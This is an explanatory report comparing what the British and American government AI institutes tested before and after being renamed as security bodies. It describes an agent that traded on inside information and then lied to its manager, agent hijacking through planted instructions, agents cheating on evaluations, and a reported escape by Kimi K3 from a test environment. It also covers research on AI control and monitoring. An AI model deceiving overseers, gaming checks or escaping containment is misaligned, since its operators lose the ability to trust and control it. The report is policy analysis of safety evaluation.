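# Whether security framing narrowed government AI evaluation from misalignment to misuse

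## What did the two institutes test before they were renamed?

In late 2023 the British and American governments each set up a technical body to test the most advanced AI models for dangers. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, or the UK institute) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, or the US centre, after its later name) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US body as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US body changed its name again in late 2026.

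"Security framing" means describing a government AI institute's task as protecting national security and preventing crime, rather than as AI safety, the earlier description. Critics say the institutes narrowed their testing to match, keeping tests related to hackers, weapons and foreign models but dropping those for AI systems acting against their operators' intentions. Others say the institutes continued that work under security language. Checking either claim requires a baseline, which here is what the two institutes had published by February 2025.

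### Three dangers and two kinds of test

Misuse is a person using an AI system to cause harm, as when a novice gets a chatbot to coach them through a cyberattack. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend. An example is a share-trading agent that trades on inside information after its operators have told it that this is illegal. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. For example, an agent might copy itself onto machines its operators don't know about, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. The categories overlap, since a person could deliberately cause loss of control by releasing a system that copies itself. But misalignment doesn't always involve loss of control, since operators could still switch off the trading agent.

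The trading agent comes from a real experiment, one of several demonstrations at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes it alongside a contrasting example, a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when pushed to do it. In that example, METR, a research lab that tests AI agents, told an agent to steal a student's login details and gave it no other input. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student accurately and drafted the email, but couldn't finish setting up an email account and a fake university website.

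Apollo Research, another outside partner, ran a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. It gave an agent a fictional company's stock portfolio to manage. One simulated employee warned the agent that the company might go bankrupt, and another passed it a tip about a coming merger. Without being told to break the law, the agent bought the stock 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had inside information, it frequently lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it was better not to admit it.

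Neither kind of test can replace the other. METR's result doesn't show whether an agent would phish someone without being asked to. Apollo's result depends heavily on the scenario the researchers built, and UK AISI cautioned against using a single example to judge how likely such behaviour is in real deployments.

A single capability test can, however, bear on more than one danger. In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of UK AISI's hacking tasks was to break out of a "chroot jail", a closed-off part of a computer's file system. An intruder with access to only part of a machine needs that skill to reach the rest, and an AI agent confined in the same way would need it to get out. The score would be the same whichever danger the testers had in mind. It is therefore hard to infer an institute's concerns from a list of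 its test domains, because a hacking test can also serve as an autonomy evaluation, which tests skills a system would need to act without human help, such as copying itself or automating AI research.

### Testers without a veto

The UK institute began with a wide remit. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four early priorities for evaluation: capabilities useful to malicious actors, societal impacts such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards (the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block harmful requests), and loss of control. Loss of control included the ability to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene, as well as the use of AI to create more powerful AI. The government also wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". The launch announcement,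 *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was equally broad, ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which officials called the most unlikely but extreme risk.

The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* records that the US body appeared at about the same time. Its work grew out of presidential orders. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Secretary to produce guidelines for testing powerful models. A National Security Memorandum of October 2024 then told the institute to advise developers on how to test for and manage risks to safety, security and trustworthiness.

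Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. According to its founding paper, the UK institute was not a regulator and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Both institutes relied on agreements with developers for access to models. They had limited time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, gave Anthropic their initial findings, and told readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release.

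The short access periods probably shaped what the institutes could test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes a pilot scheme with three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, fuller tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and deep investigations by domain experts can take several weeks. A pre-release deadline favors the quickest tests, which are mostly automated capability tests.

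### The UK institute's own programme

In the founding paper, the government promised to examine "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control. Three months later, in February 2024, UK AISI defined evaluation as assessing a system's capabilities and left tendencies out of the definition. It still planned to study autonomy as a set of abilities, testing whether systems could copy themselves online, persuade or deceive people, and create AI models more capable than themselves.

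In May 2024, UK AISI followed with detailed results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. Its staff had tested five publicly available models, which they did not name, in four areas.

The cyber tests used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text. There were 83 puzzles at high-school level, 12 at university level and 10 that experts had written privately. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but made little progress on the university ones. For chemistry and biology, the institute put together over 600 private questions and compared the models with human experts, who had web access and up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the experts. In the safeguards tests, simple attacks got every tested model to comply with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

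The agent tests are the most relevant here. UK AISI gave models software tasks to complete without human oversight and sorted the tasks by how long a human expert would need. Two models finished 20–40% of the tasks that take an expert under an hour, and none of the long ones. The institute said it ran these tests because widespread automation brings risks "both from misuse and from inadvertent misalignment", where misalignment means a model doing things humans did not intend. Misalignment was therefore an official reason for testing in 2024, although staff measured skill at software engineering.

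Three months later, in August 2024, the institute explained why it thought testing capabilities was enough for the time being. *Safety cases at AISI* set out a plan for research on models more advanced than any then in existence, "focusing on risks from loss of control and autonomy". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI reasoned that existing models lacked the abilities needed for something like irreversible loss of control, so a capability test showing that lack was sufficient evidence of safety on that point. Once models had those abilities, a safety case would need other evidence, such as evidence that a model isn't misaligned or that a monitoring system would contain it if it were. Nobody yet knew how to write such a case. UK AISI also noted an open disagreement about whether sufficiently capable models would try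 to subvert safety techniques at all.

To work on this, the institute had started collaborations with two leading AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo Research, on evaluations that examine a model's internal workings, and Redwood Research, on "AI control", which means containing a model even if it is trying to misbehave. This was the most direct work on misalignment in either institute's record before 2025, but it was a research plan for future systems and produced no test results on existing ones. The template that UK AISI published in November 2024 used only the easier "inability" argument, that a system cannot do something dangerous, in this case offensive hacking.

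Work on crime also began before the renaming. In the October 2024 post, staff still listed misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards as their areas, and said the societal impacts team had begun to look at criminal misuse.

### The two joint tests

The British and American institutes published the results of two joint pre-release evaluations, the first of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. The second, published that December, covered OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests within shared domains.

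| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | US: below human experts on three of five question sets, level on one, slightly above on one | US: below human experts on four of five sets, level on one |
| Cyber | UK: solved 90% of tasks at "technical non-expert" level and 36% at "apprentice" level. US: solved 32.5% of 40 competition challenges | UK: 79% and 46%. US: 45% |
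| Software and AI development | US: average score 57%. UK: 66% on software, 5% on machine learning, 47% on general reasoning | US: 48%. UK: 50%, 2% and 57% |
| Safeguards | Both institutes attacked the model's refusals | Not a domain of this test |

In the cyber results, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. On the US scale for AI development, 0% is the performance of an unimproved machine-learning model and 100% is its performance after the best improvement humans have made. The o1 version that the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for release, which may be why the second test no longer covered safeguards.

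The institutes said they tested biology and cyber capabilities because of misuse, to learn how far a model could help people synthesise dangerous agents or carry out attacks. Their reasons for testing software and AI development, the domain closest to autonomy, were more mixed. They wrote that measuring progress in automated AI development helps people understand AI risks generally, and that a general model might help someone build a specialised harmful one. They did not mention loss of control, although the British founding paper had listed AI that builds more powerful AI under that heading. One British task in this domain was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that steals users' access keys. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 20% of attempts and its predecessor in 50%.

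Cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read transcripts of o1's attempts at the US institute's hacking tasks. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the model might perform in real operations. The institute dropped "safety" from its name six months later.

### Misuse came first in Washington

The US institute's other work before 2025 leaned more clearly towards misuse than the British programme did. In July 2024 it issued draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). They cover the risk that people will deliberately misuse large general-purpose models, for instance to develop weapons, attack computer networks or generate child sexual abuse material. They leave bias, discrimination and hallucination to other NIST documents.

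US AISI published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January 2025, adding appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. A footnote places "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety" outside the draft's scope, which would seem to exclude most misalignment. NIST (2025) accepted public comments on the draft until 15 March.

Both drafts also quote Executive Order 14110's definition of the models they cover, which gives three examples of dangerous ability: helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The July draft includes a similar item in its list of misuses, where models might "aid deception and obfuscation", but the January draft's list omits it. The order's definition therefore covered systems that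 evade human control, but the guidelines that US AISI wrote under it, still during the Biden administration, did not address that risk. This doesn't show that the institute had decided misalignment didn't matter, since it could have covered misalignment in separate guidelines. However, it had issued no comparable draft on misalignment by the time it was renamed.

US AISI launched the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 and chaired it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. It covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". The named domains did not include autonomy or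 loss of control. One stated aim was to "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation". The taskforce continued after the renaming and by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies.

### How much propensity testing was there?

Before they were renamed, the two institutes did very little testing of whether models misbehave unprompted. UK AISI's index of posts up to February 2025 has no entry for such a test by the institute itself. The nearest thing is the insider-trading demonstration, which Apollo Research carried out and the institute showed at the summit and summarised. The US body's publication list at NIST has guidelines, joint tests and announcements for the same period, but no tests for unprompted misbehaviour. In the o1 report, both institutes described their evaluations as "limited to measuring model capabilities".

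One exception is an in-house experiment on career advice that UK AISI reported in February 2024. When staff told a model that a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When they said the parents were less affluent, the figure fell to 13%, and the model mostly suggested becoming a historian. This counts as a propensity evaluation because nobody had asked the model to discriminate. But it tested for bias, which the government removed from the institute's focus when it renamed the institute.

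The public record may understate what the institutes tested. UK AISI kept its methods confidential, published only a selection of results, and withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, neither institute had published any in-house propensity tests for misaligned action, so security framing can't have ended a public programme of such tests. If it narrowed evaluation, the effect should be visible in autonomy evaluations, in British research on loss of control, or in the absence of new misalignment tests.

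### The two readings

One reading is that security framing moved testing toward misuse and away from misalignment and autonomy. The journalist Meyer (2025) gave an early version of this view in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, written as the UK institute changed its name. He wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the "potential for AI running amok".

One interpretation is that the institutes continued their work on misalignment and autonomy but now describe it as security work. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, made the broader claim behind this interpretation when the institute was renamed, saying that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

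## What did the renaming documents drop, keep and add?

Hogarth made that remark in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release of 14 February 2025 announcing the institute's new name. Ten days later Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The American counterparts are the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which followed in July and gave the new centre more work.

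| | UK, February 2025 | US statement, June 2025 | US action plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | National security risks of the most advanced models |
| Topics removed | Bias, freedom of speech | None by name | Misinformation, diversity and climate change, from a NIST risk framework |
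| Foreign models | Test models from anywhere | Adversaries' capabilities, backdoors and influence | Similar, plus Chinese Communist Party talking points |
| AI systems acting against their operators' intentions | One paragraph of the letter | Only covert behaviour in adversaries' systems | Research on interpretability and control |

### A paragraph near the end of a letter

Kyle dropped bias from the institute's work, telling Onwurah that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. On paper, at least, the government moved its work on bias elsewhere rather than ending it.

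Most of the additions concern crime. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and look for ways to stop abusers generating images of child sexual abuse. The institute was already looking at criminal misuse, so this was less of a change than the publicity suggested. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses. Without singling out any country, Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

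It is harder to tell what the government meant to keep. In the press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence announced a "renewed focus" on protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them. Every specific danger in the release comes from people using AI to do harm, and the release mentions neither loss of control nor autonomy, though the general phrase "the most serious risks posed by the technology" could cover either. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because the release also leaves out safeguards, even though anyone studying criminal misuse would need to know how easily a model's refusals can be bypassed.

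Kyle's letter partly fills the gap. Most of it covers weapons, hacking and crime, but near the end he wrote that the government should not focus only on today's security risks. He wrote that the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had raised the possibility that risks would come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves". He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that with AI spreading through the economy and critical infrastructure, "we cannot afford to ignore them".

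This passage supports the continuity reading more than any other in the British documents, because Kyle classed misalignment as a kind of security risk, but it is weak evidence. The criminal misuse team got a partner ministry, and there was an explicit instruction to test models from any country. Kyle attached no team, partner or instruction to risks from the models themselves, and he presented them as a problem for the future. He could have written the paragraph because he wanted the institute to continue its loss-of-control research, or only to reassure a parliamentary committee. The institute's later publications are better evidence of his intent.

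### Lutnick's six tasks

Lutnick's statement starts from a different grievance, that "censorship and regulations" had for too long operated "under the guise of national security". He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators and that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". The Commerce Department made the centre the main point of contact in government for industry and gave it six tasks.

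The centre would write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The department told it to focus these evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The appendices to the US institute's misuse guidelines of January 2025 already covered all three subjects.

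The word "demonstrable" could narrow the task, and the department didn't define it. It most naturally means a risk that testers can show now, rather than one that people forecast. That reading would rule out irreversible loss of control, which UK AISI itself had thought beyond the models of 2024, but not an agent that lies to its manager in a test, which Apollo Research had demonstrated in 2023. The words "such as" also leave the list open. A bigger obstacle to propensity evaluations is that the task covers "capabilities", and a tendency to deceive is not a capability. The two institutes had, however, accepted the same limit when they tested o1 the year before.

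Two of the tasks concern the AI systems of "adversaries", the US government's term for rival states, in practice mostly China. The centre would compare American and adversary systems and track the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would also look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden flaw or trigger that lets whoever planted it get into a system or change what it does.

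This is the only place in the statement where the department describes an AI system behaving badly without its user knowing, and it covers only systems from rival states. Covert behaviour counts as misalignment in the sense used here only if a model picked it up in training without anybody wanting it to, which excludes a backdoor planted by the developer. Under this task, the centre would look for such misalignment in a Chinese model but not in an American one. To examine an American model for it, staff would have to use the second task, by treating the behaviour as a capability with national security consequences, or the statement's introduction, which refers more broadly to "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad".

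The remaining tasks involve other agencies and other governments. The centre would develop and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The three departments already had members on the TRAINS Taskforce, so this too continued from 2024. The centre would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and work to ensure American dominance of international standards. These tasks were a change of direction, since the same body had joined an international network to advance AI safety seven months earlier.

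The statement does not mention loss of control, autonomy or deception, and it uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. But the US government had dropped its official language about systems that evade human control before the renaming, when President Trump rescinded President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025. Lutnick's department did not replace that language, though the US institute's guidelines had never adopted it either.

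### What the action plan added

The White House's plan is mostly about winning a technological race with China, and several of the centre's new tasks follow from that. The centre was to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and help gather and share intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad. This use of "alignment" has nothing to do with what AI researchers mean by misalignment. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported two tasks that closely follow Lutnick's list: evaluating the national security risks of the most advanced models in partnership with their developers, and looking for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, particularly in critical infrastructure.

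Even the White House's case for testing American models refers to foreign ones. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes its argument that, because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This argument gives testers a reason to measure what an adversary could do with a model, but much less reason to ask whether the model would obey its American operators.

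One section of the plan does bear directly on misalignment, titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to try to explain why it produced a given output. The White House called for a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the stated reason was that unpredictable AI systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work. Breaking Defense, which covers the military, quoted the plan's statement that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". The same section proposed "AI hackathons" with outside experts. Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan* lists CAISI and the National Science Foundation as DARPA's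 partners.

If a commander can't predict what an AI system will do, that is a misalignment problem, even if the Pentagon calls it something else. The section is therefore the best support for the continuity reading in any of the American texts, and it shows how concern about a system's own behaviour can survive as concern about military reliability. But it describes a research programme rather than a plan for testing models, and DARPA leads the work, with the centre only assisting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, placed this research "at the heart of the AI Action Plan", which overstates the importance of one of about 30 policy headings. The plan's introduction also promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could include misalignment, but it doesn't name those risks.

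The plan also echoed Kyle's treatment of bias. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The government was to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, observed in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the behaviour of language models often emerges in training and not from a developer's deliberate choice. This matters beyond politics, because a mandate to look for malice in foreign models assumes that somebody put it there, whereas misalignment can arise without anyone intending it.

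The US government later gave bodies other than the centre a mandate to test advanced AI, and this one was about cyber risk. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 in response to the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. The order set up a new benchmarking process for these models and assigned it to the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, acting through bodies that include the National Security Agency.

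### The same tasks under a third name

In late 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In Washington, "super intelligence" had become a synonym for artificial intelligence. To an AI safety researcher the name would still suggest a large change of subject, because "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, the kind such researchers most fear losing control of. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal cable extended the new wording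 to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged.

The centre's task list supports the same interpretation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page from November 2026, lists the six tasks of June 2025 in the same order and almost the same words. "SI" replaces "AI" throughout, and "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which Lutnick's department had named as a partner on standards. The list keeps "demonstrable risks" and its three examples, still attributes covert behaviour to adversaries' systems, and still omits loss of control. The page also links to a post by the centre's researchers on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, so staff had done at least some work on misbehaving models under a mandate that never mentions them.

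A body can change a good deal while its task list stays the same, and a comparison of mandates would not show those changes. An Associated Press report from that month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently begun answering informally to a White House office. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

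### A network without "safety"

The international network that the US institute had joined in November 2024 also changed its name. At its launch in San Francisco, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), from nine countries and the European Union, described themselves as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

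"Security" did not replace "safety" in the network's new name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the need for a science of measurement to match, and presents public trust as a route to wider adoption. The network's first guidance, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. An evaluator could use all of these methods to test whether a model helps with bioweapons or whether it deceives.

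Governments dropped "safety" from the network's name without adding "security", which complicates any argument that "security" replaced "safety". Not every member followed Britain and America in renaming its own institute. The Canadian and Singaporean bodies were both still called AI safety institutes when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

### The first reactions, against the texts

Meyer's line about AI "running amok" accurately described the press release. But he had also asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on future AI getting out of control, and there he assumed a change the government hadn't announced. Kyle's letter, ten days later, is evidence against the stronger claim that the institute had dropped this focus, because Kyle told Parliament that risks from the models themselves mattered, although the letter doesn't show that anyone would test for those risks.

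Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, objected to a change the government had made openly. He told Meyer that the government appeared to be "signaling it no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern", and that a range of harms might go unaddressed. The documents support him on the AI Security Institute's own work. Kyle's letter points to a funding challenge and a programme on AI assurance as other work that would deal with bias, but neither is a substitute for a government team testing the most advanced models.

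Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, instead took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of advanced AI. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under the banner of security could clear unready systems for use, and she wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. Her concern about industry had a basis in the text, since the same press release announced a government agreement with Anthropic on public services. Her inference about the military goes further than the documents, which describe the laboratory helping to assess AI's risks and dual-use capabilities but contain no plan for military deployment. She criticises the renaming, but her statement doesn't mention loss of control and so doesn't support the narrowing reading.

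In the US, Paulo Carvao (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, responded the day after Lutnick's announcement. He saw a continuing commitment to standards, with the emphasis moving "from safety to secure innovation", and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. A month later, he and two co-authors were more critical in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). They described a turn from reducing long-term risk toward speed and competitiveness. They called a security-based approach measurable "but potentially narrow", and asked the centre to preserve long-term safety research.

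Part of their case fits the statement closely. In March 2025, OpenAI had suggested that the government reimagine the institute as a "front door" for industry, and Lutnick's department made the centre industry's "primary point of contact". They also counted 10,068 public comments on the coming action plan and found that close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. That figure concerns what the public wanted from AI policy as a whole, so it is weak evidence of what the centre would test. Their contrast between the old institute and the new centre is also too sharp, because they judged the old one by its founding mission rather than its misuse guidelines.

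MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports the opposite view from Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and noted that the centre would examine both domestic and foreign models. The statement supports Carson if the core mission was testing for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, but not if it included the evasion of human control that Biden's order had named. Carson did not mention the new duty to resist foreign regulation. The trade publication MeriTalk took Lutnick to mean that the rebrand "won't abandon safety concerns". Lutnick promised security by national security standards, and whether that includes safety from the models themselves is disputed.

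## Which models and dangers has the US centre tested since June 2025?

The tests that the US Commerce Department has published since June 2025 are the best evidence for the view that security framing narrowed government AI evaluation from misalignment to misuse. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published five model assessments. All five covered Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison. Most of the tests measured how capable the models were, and most of the rest measured how easily someone could hijack or misuse them. In two assessments, the centre also examined how models behaved with no attacker involved, but only to measure Chinese political influence.

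| Models and publication date | What the centre tested | Main numbers | Behaviour without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Performance, cost, hijacking, safeguards, party narratives, adoption | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests when testers used a trick prompt; US models answered 8% | Political narratives only |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption | Solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks; GPT-5 solved 73.5% | Censorship only |
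| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | About 8 months behind leading US models | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, safeguards | Scored 21% on writing software exploits; Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with the UK institute | Cyber only | Scored 32% on writing exploits; completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | No |

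The DeepSeek study was the broadest of the five. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of these tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

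### Political behaviour, but not deception

Counting how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party narratives is a propensity evaluation, because nobody tells the model to repeat them. CAISI ran a similar test on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. This is poor evidence about misalignment, since a Chinese developer may well want its model to follow the party line. But it shows that CAISI could measure a model's behaviour as well as its skill when the White House asked it to. In its action plan, the White House requested censorship tests but made no similar request for tests of deception.

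The three assessments from 2026 no longer include censorship results either, so the only kind of propensity evaluation that the administration had ordered dropped out of the published work within a year. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

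### Ranking a rival's models

Much of this work was about competition, as the DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment shows. CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks into a single score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method assumes that the probability of a model solving a task is a logistic function of the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The centre estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times better. The centre put DeepSeek's lag at eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

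Of the five domains behind that score, only cyber is a danger that Lutnick's department named in the centre's mandate. Abstract reasoning and olympiad mathematics do not meaningfully test for misuse. The complaint that testing narrowed from misalignment to misuse is therefore slightly inaccurate for this model. The centre published a comparison of national capabilities, which found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, but it published no results on safeguards.

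CAISI tested safeguards again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In the hijacking tests, the model worked as an office assistant with access to emails, calendars and documents in which testers had hidden malicious instructions. They tried the best of 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks presented without malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

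All of these security tests involve a person with bad intentions, either the user or someone who has planted a message for the model to find. The results are useful to a company choosing a model, but GLM-5.2 could have got the same marks on every test even if it habitually lied to honest users about whether it had finished its work.

### Kimi K3 and the missing question

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could from each. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41.

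The institutes also told Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself "when directed to do so". The scope was narrow partly because how Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

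According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August during a third party's performance testing and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported the escape, quoted by Khanna, said the model was "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". Weeks earlier, the July assessment had established that Kimi K3 had hacking skills and that its safeguards wouldn't stop it from using them for a user who asked. The assessment did not estimate the model's propensity to break out of a test without being asked.

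In the joint tests of 2024, the US institute tested how well a model could improve machine-learning models. No published assessment from Kimi K2 Thinking onward lists a similar test. These assessments instead measure ordinary software engineering, for example by having a model rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. This counts as a narrowing on autonomy, but a modest one, because the institutes had not tied the 2024 test to loss of control.

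### American models, tested in private

The centre has also tested American systems but has published very little about them. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the centre, working with the UK institute, had helped the two companies find security issues in their systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. NIST said the purpose was to protect American companies from AI security risks, "including malicious cyber actors", so here too the threat came from outsiders.

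The centre has not published most of its evaluation results. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre test their models before release. NIST added that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. By then the centre had published three assessments under its new name, and two joint tests with the UK under its old name, the US AI Safety Institute.

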